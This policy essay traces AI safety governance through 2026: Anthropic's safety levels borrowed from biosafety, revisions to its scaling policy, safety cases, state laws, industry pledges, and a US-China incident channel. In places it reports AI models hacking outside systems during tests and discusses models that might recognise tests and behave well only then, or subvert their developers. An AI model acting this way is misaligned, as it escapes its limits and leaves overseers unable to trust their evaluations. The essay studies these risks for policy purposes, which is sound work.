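Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom bank regulators place inside large banks. This is a documented borrowing from finance rather than biology, but it leaves out the examiners' power. Bank examiners work for a government agency that can fine a bank or order it to stop a practice, and the bank cannot dismiss them, whereas the evaluator METR can only publish its views.

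Biosafety committees also had more power than METR has, because biologists needed their approval and NIH could cut off funding. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in decisions about developing AI.

A reasonable argument against giving evaluators a veto yet is that they would often have only their personal judgement to enforce. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies do not make standard claims that an outsider could check. A biosafety committee in 1976, by contrast, could look up the containment required for mouse DNA in a table. The table rested partly on guesses, but everyone could see what it required.

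Apollo's work at OpenAI may help with this, because it starts from four definite claims:

- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers.
- Determined testing does not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

An evaluator can find evidence against any of these, and a regulator could eventually require a company to support them before it goes further.

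Only a law could impose such a requirement on a company that pays for its own research. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Once the audits begin in 2028, a large developer will not be able to avoid outside examination by ending an agreement or refusing a request, as Anthropic refused one from the British safety institute.

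An annual audit is still a weaker check than approval in advance. OpenAI released several major models in 2026 alone, so an auditor who comes once a year will mostly examine decisions the company has already carried out. Amodei included auditing and embedded evaluators among the principles he proposed for legislation in November, and Anthropic has set itself a deadline of 15 December to propose how governments could support the evaluators' funding, access and independence.

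## Biosafety levels become AI safety levels, 2023–2026

An auditor needs rules to check a company against, and AI companies have mostly written their own. Anthropic published the first of these safety frameworks in September 2023 and described its AI safety levels (ASLs) as "modeled loosely after" the biosafety levels (Anthropic, 2023). The biosafety levels grew out of the containment rules biologists used in the 1970s.

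The policy also acknowledged the work of Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and ARC Evals, the group that later became METR. They were already developing a framework for "responsible scaling", and Anthropic designed its commitments in the same spirit. The numbered grades and the principle that precautions should rise with danger came from biology. The plan to test models as they grow, and to stop if the precautions aren't ready, probably owes more to ARC Evals. The borrowing from biology is well documented, but it is smaller than the name suggests.

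### How an AI safety level works

The 2023 policy dealt with two kinds of risk. Deployment risks come from people using a model. Containment risks come from merely having one, because a thief could copy its weights or the model could escape its developers' control. The scheme worked as follows:

1. Anthropic described a dangerous capability, such as helping people make biological weapons much more than search engines and textbooks do.
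2. It tested models for early signs of that capability whenever their "effective compute" grew fourfold, or after three months of other improvements. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the methods.
3. The tests included a safety margin, so that a model should trigger them before it became dangerous.
4. If a model triggered them, Anthropic needed stronger containment before training it further and stronger safeguards before releasing it.
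5. If these weren't ready, the company had to pause.

Level 1 was for models that plainly could not cause a catastrophe, such as a chess program. The best models of 2023 were at level 2. They could give some information about biological weapons, but too unreliably to be useful. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it scored 50 per cent on a set of tasks meant to reveal an early ability to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic left level 4 undefined but promised to write tests for it before training a level 3 model.

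### The two systems side by side

| | Biosafety levels | AI safety levels |
|---|---|---|
| What they grade | Precautions for work with a known organism | Precautions for a model whose abilities testers have to discover |
| Main evidence | Laboratory infections, infectious doses, how a disease spreads | Test results, experts' attempts to misuse the model, forecasts |
| Who writes them | The CDC and NIH | The company that sells the model |
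| Who applies them | The laboratory, often with a biosafety committee | The company's chief executive and its "Responsible Scaling Officer" |
| What gives them force | Mainly conditions on grants | The company's board, and since 2026 some state law |
| How they change | Government agencies revise them; NIH gave public notice of changes to its DNA guidelines | The board approves a change, and the company publishes it by the day it takes effect |

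Anthropic needed a safety margin because a model keeps gaining abilities during training, whereas a germ in a laboratory stays about as dangerous from one day to the next. Testers can also miss an ability that someone later finds a way to bring out.

The AI levels have more in common with the first NIH guidelines than with biosafety levels, because both relied on guesses about hazards nobody had seen. NIH could relax its rules after years of safe experiments with the same laboratory strain of bacteria, but AI companies replace their models every few months, so a good record with one model is much weaker evidence that the next will be safe.

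Anthropic's borrowing from biosafety was what Dolowitz and Marsh call an incomplete transfer. Anthropic copied the levels but not the outside body that writes them or the funder that can withdraw its money. It could hardly have copied either, since AI companies had no such overseer and paid for their own research.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The first version scored each model from low to critical in four areas, including cybersecurity and persuasion. With safeguards in place, every score had to be medium or lower for OpenAI to release a model, and high or lower for it to continue development. In April 2025 the company reduced the scale to two levels. A model with "high" capability needs safeguards before release, and one with "critical" capability also needs them during development.

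Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework followed in May 2024. For each kind of danger, it defines a "critical capability level" at which a model without extra protection could do serious harm. Its tests are meant to raise an alert before a model reaches that level.

Neither company modelled its grades on the biosafety levels, so building such a scheme did not require the comparison with biology, though the comparison was useful for explaining one. Anthropic credits its own policy with pushing both companies towards similar frameworks, according to MarketNews' *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a summary of an Anthropic announcement. The order of events is consistent with this claim, but the British government had also asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023.

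Both rivals soon qualified their promises. In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others in the field did the same. Two months later, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

### Level 3 comes into use, May 2025

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 safeguards, the first time it had used them. It applied them as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model could give serious help to someone with basic technical training who wanted to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had ruled this out for earlier models. It had not established that Claude Opus 4 could give such help.

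Programs called classifiers checked conversations and blocked dangerous questions and answers about such weapons. Anthropic also limited how fast data could leave the computers that held the model's weights, so that a thief would need longer to copy them and staff would have more time to notice. In July OpenAI took a similar precaution by treating ChatGPT Agent as "high" capability in biology without definite proof that it was.

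These two decisions are good evidence that the frameworks changed what companies did. The frameworks made the companies act before the danger was certain, as Asilomar's organisers had recommended. The companies still released both models, as one would expect under a containment rule.

Anthropic had narrowed the level 3 security standard eight days before the launch, according to the revision record at the end of its policy. The standard no longer had to protect the weights against sophisticated insiders or employees working for a foreign state. The company argued that the main danger was a trick that would let large numbers of users past the safeguards, and that few employees could steal the weights. The argument is reasonable, but the timing shows how easily a company can adjust its own rule just before having to meet it.

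### Nine versions in three years

| Date | Version | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 1.0 | Defines levels 2 and 3 and promises a pause if safeguards fall behind |
| October 2024 | 2.0 | Asks for an argument that a model is well short of a threshold, in place of fixed tests; adds a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; doubles the three-month testing interval |
| March 2025 | 2.1 | Splits the research threshold in two; drops the promise to define each level's tests in advance |
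| May 2025 | 2.2 | Narrows the level 3 security standard |
| February 2026 | 3.0 | Rewrites the policy and makes the promise to pause conditional |
| April 2026 | 3.1 | Clarifies the research threshold; says the company may also pause in other circumstances |
| April 2026 | 3.2 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic, demand outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
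| May 2026 | 3.3 | Redefines the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| July 2026 | 3.4 | Redefines the research threshold again; requires the company to disclose when it has cut material from a public risk report |

Version 3.4 was still in force when Anthropic last updated its policy page, on 2 December 2026.

From October 2024, an AI safety level referred only to a set of safeguards and no longer to the AI model itself. This early change brought the levels closer to the biosafety levels they were based on, which properly describe a laboratory's precautions rather than the organism.

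Within two and a half years, Anthropic had largely given up the part of the scheme that most resembled the biosafety levels. In March 2025 it explained that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". A model might be an expert programmer but a poor biologist, so a single number describes it badly. Since February 2026 the company has used the levels only for protections it already has. For future models, it now describes the argument a developer should be able to make, having found a fixed list of controls "overly rigid".

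### What became of the promise to stop

Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called the promise to pause perhaps the most notable part of the original policy. In May 2025, Anthropic still described the policy as a public promise that it would neither train nor release a model that could cause a catastrophe without adequate safeguards.

Version 3.0 replaced this with two narrower promises. Both apply only to models that cross the threshold for automated AI research:

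- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if the company comes to believe it has lost its lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

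Neither promise covers a close race in which some competitors are careless or secretive, which is roughly the situation Amodei describes. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports his view that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it will often not know enough to tell whether either condition holds.

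The company's main reason is that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that stopped could no longer do safety research. MarketNews reports that Anthropic thought a company acting alone could hardly meet the requirements of the higher levels. In a statement quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Joliot gave Szilard a similar answer in 1939, accepting secrecy in principle but only if every laboratory joined.

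Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its word. Some went further and said that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. By November, criticism was mounting from a safety community that Anthropic had once counted as its closest ally, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

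Anthropic warned in its 2023 policy that the policy would change, but it also gave readers good reason to think that it would not use competition as an excuse. In a footnote, it wrote that if other companies' language models posed a catastrophic risk, that did not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to do so. Under the 2026 policy, the company can argue that its models add little to the danger others already create, if its board and the Trust approve. Anthropic relaxed its promise while warning that the risks were growing, whereas NIH had relaxed its rules as fears faded.

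In exchange, the company committed to publishing more. It issues a risk report every three to six months and sets public safety goals, which it calls "not hard commitments". One goal was to build an internal method of bypassing its biological and chemical weapons safeguards, and for that method to find at least as many weaknesses as the hundreds of outsiders in its reward programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reported success in October 2026, almost three months early. Such goals may improve safety more than a promise nobody expects to keep, but here too the company itself judges whether it has met them.

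### The research threshold, November 2026

The threshold for automated AI research matters because a company that crosses it may start to produce all other dangerous capabilities faster than anyone can prepare for them. Anthropic would cross it if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution doubled the pace of progress.

In the policy's example of a doubling, a company normally triples both the computing power it uses and the efficiency of its methods each year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, and effective compute would grow 81-fold (9 × 9). To count, the doubling must also look likely to lead to still faster progress. Since July 2026, it has not counted if AI merely offsets a slowdown from other causes and the overall pace stays level.

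In August, Anthropic reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version's figures. Even so, most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the mid-July models had not crossed the threshold.

Zinner traces how Anthropic changed the prospectus for its planned public share sale. In the 26 October version, Anthropic warned that it might notice a significant acceleration only after it had happened. In the 2 November version, it admitted that this had already occurred. In the 10 November version, it stated that it had met the threshold, based on its overall pace and what it expected of later models, not on what current models had shown. The day before, it had said that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not appear to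 meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one.

Counting expectations makes sense because measurements of progress come after the research that caused it. But METR had to omit Anthropic's forecasts for future models from its published assessment, and the prospectus did not specify how much acceleration the company expected or when. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision.

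Crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to keeping and analysing records of all its critical AI development work, carrying out ambitious security research, testing its models' behaviour systematically and publishing the results with outside review. Stronger measures, such as protecting the weights against most state-backed thieves, are only recommendations for the whole industry. Under the policy in force until February, the company would have had to stop if its safeguards were inadequate for such a threshold. Later in November, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, but its list of measures for the threshold did not require the delay.

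### The safety case

The arguments that Anthropic now asks for come from engineering. This second documented borrowing has outlasted the numbered levels. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, about the October 2024 version, says that the company drew on risk management in "other high-consequence industries". Its record of revisions describes the new assessments as "inspired by safety case methodologies".

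A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. The practice developed in British nuclear power and spread to other hazardous industries. Britain required offshore oil operators to produce safety cases after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

The operator of a reactor might claim, for instance, that it can always cool the core after a power failure. That claim depends on smaller ones about generators, pumps and staff, each of which needs its own tests, calculations or maintenance records. A reviewer can then challenge any part of the argument. Under a biosafety level, a laboratory follows a list of precautions and does not have to argue that they are enough. A list works well when people have long experience of a hazard, but a new kind of machine may fail in ways nobody anticipated.

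In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues described four arguments an AI developer could use to show that a model is safe: it is unable to cause a catastrophe, controls would stop it from causing one, it would behave well even if it could do harm, or trustworthy AI advisers judge it safe. The first argument is the easiest to test but stops working as models become more capable.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is organised much like a safety case. Its section on models that might act against their developers' wishes rests on eight numbered claims. One is that the models are very unlikely to have severe, undetected harmful tendencies that affect their behaviour everywhere. Four supporting claims draw on earlier models, experiments with adversarial training, the way Anthropic trained these models, and its tests of their behaviour. Alone, each supports only a conclusion of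 "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

Four moderately strong reasons can together make a very strong case if they are largely independent, as Fouchier assumed his laboratory's precautions were. But a model that recognised tests and behaved well during them could undermine several of Anthropic's reasons at once. The report acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

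OpenAI adopted safety cases in 2026, a few months after Axios reported that the company would rewrite its safety rules. Its November post *Managing frontier AI risk*, which followed two pauses in training, describes safety cases as evidence-based safety arguments. OpenAI now also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. The first review addresses harm inside the company before release, a danger that earlier frameworks tended to neglect.

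In the British nuclear industry, the operator writes the safety case and a regulator decides whether it is good enough. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make that decision, and no American law yet requires a regulator's approval. This matters because a safety case needs a sceptical reader. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. An official inquiry found that its safety case was full of errors, partly because the people who wrote it had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe. An AI company that has already spent heavily on a model has at least as much reason to assume the model is safe. Anthropic says in its own policy that third parties should ideally decide which arguments are adequate.

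Other companies could supply some of the scrutiny. In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Bhardwaj argues that one AI company's mistake could hurt the others, and that they could learn from how the nuclear industry regulated itself. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, American nuclear operators set up a body that inspects and rates their plants, and poor ratings can raise a plant's insurance costs. But those operators also had a government regulator that could shut them down, which gave them a strong reason to take their colleagues' criticism seriously.

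### From voluntary frameworks to legal duties

California was the first state to give the AI companies' frameworks legal force. Its law SB 53, in effect since January 2026, places its main duties on companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must write, publish and follow a safety framework that explains how the company decides whether a model has a dangerous capability and how it responds. A company may revise the framework, but must publish significant changes and the reasons for them within 30 days. It must also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation.

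New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation.

The duty to follow a published framework is a considerable change from 2023, when a company that ignored its own rules risked only embarrassment. But the laws let each company set its own thresholds and decide which safeguards are enough. This gives companies a legal reason to keep their frameworks vague, since breaking a firm promise can now be illegal. Anthropic also handles legal requirements such as California's in separate documents, so a promise that appears only in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* may not be enforceable under the state's law.

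Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, describes both laws as transparency measures suited to a time when the dangers were still unclear. He now wants rules modelled on those for aircraft, under which qualified outsiders would have to test models and the government could block any that failed. His proposal doesn't mention biosafety levels. Congress could make the frameworks voluntary again by overriding the state laws with a weaker federal one, so Amodei wants any federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", as Lotz (2026) quotes him in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

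## Pledges by AI researchers, companies and governments, 2015–2026

AI researchers and companies made promises for about a decade before California's law required any of them to keep one. The best-known early promises came from a January 2017 meeting at Asilomar, the conference centre where biologists had ended their moratorium in 1975. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) organised the meeting. The physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and others had started the institute in 2014 to reduce catastrophic risks from technology.

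More than 100 people attended the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) 2017 conference at Asilomar, including AI researchers, company founders, economists and philosophers. The organisers had drafted a list of principles from recommendations in earlier reports. Attendees revised the draft in small groups and then answered a survey, and FLI kept only the 23 principles that at least 90 per cent of them supported. These include that teams building AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and that an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided. Thousands of people later signed the list, including Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI. Because the threshold was so high, a small minority could block any principle that went against their interests, which probably helps explain why the wording is so loose.

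Blue and Hogan (2024) argue in *Getting democracy wrong* that FLI adopted the worst part of the biologists' model, which is that the people developing a technology decide what the public debate about it should cover. They also find the principles vague and incomplete. The one on personal data, for example, covers data that people generate but not data that others collect about them.

Some of the biologists had already lost confidence in the model. In 2000 Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers who had lectured the scientists in 1975, brought many of the original organisers back to Asilomar, along with historians, philosophers and officials. Blue and Hogan recount that the group agreed the model no longer suited even biotechnology, partly because commercial interests had made it hard to trust scientists to govern themselves.

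The 1975 Asilomar statement on recombinant DNA ended a moratorium and led to rules backed by a research funder. When the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published the Asilomar AI Principles in 2017, nobody had stopped any research, and FLI did not call for a pause until 2023. FLI gave research grants from $10 million that Elon Musk had donated, but the companies building the largest models did not need its money. The principles were not binding, and neither was the 2018 resolution in which the California legislature endorsed them. FLI's borrowing from biology is well documented, but it borrowed mostly the location and format of the 1975 meeting.

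### Promises about weapons

FLI had already published an open letter in July 2015 against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. The signatories wrote that most chemists and biologists did not want to build chemical or biological weapons, and that most AI researchers felt the same about AI weapons. They wanted governments to ban autonomous weapons by treaty.

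In April 2018 more than 50 AI researchers announced that they would stop all collaboration with KAIST, a leading South Korean university, until its president promised not to develop autonomous weapons. KAIST had opened a laboratory with the arms maker Hanwha Systems. The president gave the assurance within days, and the researchers called off the boycott.

That July FLI published a pledge to "neither participate in nor support" the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. About 2,400 people and 160 organisations signed at first, including Google's DeepMind. The wording is close to that of the 1985 missile-defence pledge, but this is only a parallel.

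Google made its own pledge in response to employee protests over its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. In the spring of 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a letter that began, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." About a dozen resigned. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a list of AI uses that the company would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that violated international norms. Google would still work with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training.

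The promise had some effect. In October 2018 Google dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. But other companies carried on with Maven.

Google deleted the list on 4 February 2025, which it could do without anyone's permission. Hassabis, who had signed the 2018 pledge, and his colleague James Manyika wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. The new principles asked for human oversight and for benefits that substantially outweigh the risks. OpenAI had made a similar change in January 2024, when it removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policy but kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons.

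### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic would not allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that fire without a human decision. Early in 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company accept all lawful uses. This would have removed most of the limit on weapons, because no US law forbids autonomous weapons and the Pentagon's own directive requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

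Dario Amodei refused. He thought that current models were too unreliable to control autonomous weapons, though he did not object to such weapons in principle. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Such a label can also lead other military contractors to stop doing business with a company. The same night, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI said the agreement kept the same two limits, but they rested largely on existing law and Pentagon policy, which the government can change.

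Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California blocked the measures while the case continued. But in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

### What a signature cost

Most people who signed the 2018 pledge gave up nothing, since they worked at universities or for companies that had no plans to make weapons. The biologists who signed the 1974 letter put off experiments they were better placed than anyone else to do, and the physicists who refused missile-defence money turned down grants and risked losing others. The Google employees who resigned over Maven made a comparable sacrifice. Those who signed the staff letter risked annoying their employer, as did the AI company employees who in July 2026 asked the US government to help pace AI development.

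Signing a pledge can be useful even when it requires little of the signatories. Campaigners against landmines succeeded partly by making the weapon disreputable, and for that purpose the number of signatories matters more than what each gives up. But the armed forces that might use autonomous weapons did not sign, and they have continued to adopt AI. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that AI now has a key role on the battlefield, citing AI-directed strikes in the war with Iran. Such strikes may still involve a human decision, so they do not necessarily break the pledge, but it seems to have done little to slow military use of AI.

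Pledges became more expensive for companies to keep over time. Maven was a small contract for Google in 2018. By 2025 military AI was a growing market in which Google's rivals were already working, and Google gave up its promise without penalty. Anthropic kept its limits when they became expensive. It had written them into the terms on which the Pentagon used its models, so the Pentagon could not simply ignore them. But the customer was a government, which could punish the company for insisting on them.

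### Eight promises to the White House

On 21 July 2023 seven companies made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to:

- have staff and outsiders probe new models for dangers before release
- share information about risks with one another and with governments
- protect the weights of unreleased models from thieves
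- encourage outsiders to find and report flaws, for instance by paying rewards
- develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images
- publish the abilities and limits of their models
- study the risks of AI to society
- build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change

The rewards for reporting flaws were already standard practice in computer security. The commitments about particular models covered only models more powerful than the best then available. The companies planned to keep their commitments only until regulations on much the same subjects came into force. By July 2024, nine more companies had joined, bringing the total to 16.

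In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of them scored zero. A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence of the promised protection. Some of these companies may have protected their weights well and sensibly kept the details private, but an outsider could not have distinguished them from companies that ignored the promise.

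At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a more specific promise to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. The deadline and the requirement to publish made this promise easier to check, and most of the larger American companies published something. The promises about openness were easier to dispute. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its best model, but did not publish a safety document on it until weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its word. Google said it had kept its commitments, and no official was responsible for deciding who was right.

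### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named with President Trump's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed a pledge in 2023, did not sign.

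A series of failures had come first, including the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models during tests. By then Anthropic had reported four such cases, and Meta had disclosed an incident of its own. The accord calls for four layers of controls and auditing:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment (whether they act as their developers intend) during training and use. The controls cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from breaking into systems in unintended ways.
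2. A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

This arrangement looks much more like the system for checking the accounts of large American companies than like biosafety or nuclear secrecy. That system also combines internal controls, outside auditors and an independent board committee. Without evidence of where the drafters got the idea, we can't say they borrowed it from accounting. Congress gave the accounting system legal force in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed. Executives who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison, and a public body inspects the auditors.

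The accord has no such force. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as a deliberately light-touch pact that makes self-regulation the official response to the failures. The signatories acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

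On the same afternoon, Basu adds, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The second and fourth layers are meant to address this problem by taking a warning past the managers responsible to a separate team and then to the board. They would work only if the board was willing to overrule those managers.

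The accord is weaker than the 2023 commitments in one respect. In 2023 companies promised to tell the public about their models, whereas under the accord reports from the four layers go to a committee of the company's own board. Wang and colleagues could score the 2023 commitments because companies had to keep some of them in public, and scoring the accord would be much harder. Anthropic and OpenAI brought in outside evaluators that autumn, but Amodei and Sam Altman had also promised this separately, so it is hard to know whether the accord changed anything.

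### A warning line between Washington and Beijing

That same month, at talks in New York on 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng that their countries warn each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), Bessent presented this as a communication channel, not a treaty. The US kept its export controls on AI chips, the issue China most wanted to reopen, out of the discussion.

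Xi Jinping visited Washington that week, and on 26 September the US and Chinese governments confirmed an agreement on AI (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). It sets up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a meeting due in November, and a separate channel for incidents. Some people likened the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), but neither government had explained which incidents would count.

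Experts had done some of the preparatory work in unofficial talks, as the Pugwash scientists had for nuclear testing. Since 2019 the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have brought together American and Chinese specialists in AI and national security. At first the specialists defined basic terms differently, so they wrote a glossary. They also agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to launch nuclear weapons, and Brookings (2025) notes that Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed this principle in November 2024.

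Two participants published further proposals shortly before the 2026 summit. Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wanted a shared definition of "meaningful human control", because the two countries could otherwise use the phrase to mean different things. He also proposed a military hotline, which could help if, for example, one country's defensive AI responded automatically to suspicious activity and the other country's systems treated the response as an attack and retaliated. A call could establish that the first response was an accident, or at least that the government responsible was still investigating. According to AsiaOne, neither government had publicly endorsed these proposals.

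The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, also proposed an "AI red phone", along with a joint definition of what would count as a genuine security threat. So many people suggested a hotline that it is hard to say whose proposal persuaded the governments. The experts openly drew on nuclear diplomacy, but Bessent compared the channel to the handling of "any cross-border activity", so the borrowing is less well documented for the officials.

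### The nuclear model and its missing list

In *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, a post for the Union of Concerned Scientists, Al-Sayed (2026) says the usual precedent is the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center. The United States and the Soviet Union each agreed in 1987 to set one up, and the two centres keep a line open 24 hours a day. She thinks Trump and Xi could follow this model if they avoid its limitations.

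The nuclear centres mostly handle routine messages, unlike the 1963 hotline between national leaders. Under various agreements, each government has had to notify the other, in a fixed format, of events such as missile test launches. The purpose of the AI channel is closer to that of a 1971 agreement, in which the two governments promised to tell each other at once about any accidental or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon. In each case officials knew what they had to report, and most of the events concerned weapons that their own government controlled.

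The AI channel had no such list by mid-November. Neither government had disclosed who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche's warning that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

A hotline is also useless if nobody answers it. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* reports that calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after a mid-air collision near Hainan in 2001. Calls on the two countries' defence telephone link need 48 hours' notice, and China did not use the link in 2023 when an American aircraft shot down a Chinese balloon. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University,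 quoted by AsiaOne, says Chinese officials will not talk until their leaders have settled on a response, which can take days. A staffed centre that exchanges routine notices might avoid some of these problems, because junior officials could send an agreed form without deciding anything.

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classes the channel as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step to reduce secrecy and the risk of accidental war. The channel doesn't limit either country's AI and includes no means of verification. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, thinks the dialogue should go further and aim for agreements that constrain China's development of AI and, modestly, America's. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* objects that this would turn the dialogue into an arms-control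 negotiation. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* likewise advises starting with one or two narrow topics, as the two governments did with nuclear command in 2024. Given how little either government had agreed to by November, the narrower approach looks more likely to produce something that works.

### The case against nuclear analogies

Three days after the governments announced the channel, Gibbons argued in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026) that comparisons with nuclear weapons were misdirecting AI policy. She finds such comparisons throughout the AI policy debate. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI first, and in 2025 the US energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". People who want stricter rules also draw on nuclear history, proposing an AI version of the International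 Atomic Energy Agency or the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Gibbons thinks the nuclear analogy is useful where it draws attention to how much power one person can hold. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide more or less alone to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. But a nuclear weapon kills when a government uses it, whereas a released model does most of its harm later, when many separate users misuse it. Companies also offer models to the public to use and improve, which no government has ever done with nuclear weapons. Gibbons wants policy to give the US government time to deal with these threats.

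The original Manhattan Project supports her worry about racing, since most of its scientists kept working after it was clear that no German bomb was coming. An AI race differs because both countries really are competing. But the example is still a reason to check what a rival is doing before giving up precautions to stay ahead, and a communication channel might help.

The case for the nuclear model is therefore strongest on the narrow matter of reporting accidents, which rival governments found useful even though they distrusted each other and agreed on little else. Cold War practice also applies directly, rather than by analogy, where AI could affect nuclear weapons, as when Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control nuclear launches. The nuclear model is much less helpful for inspections or for limiting who has the technology, since copies of an AI model's weights are far harder to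 count than warheads.

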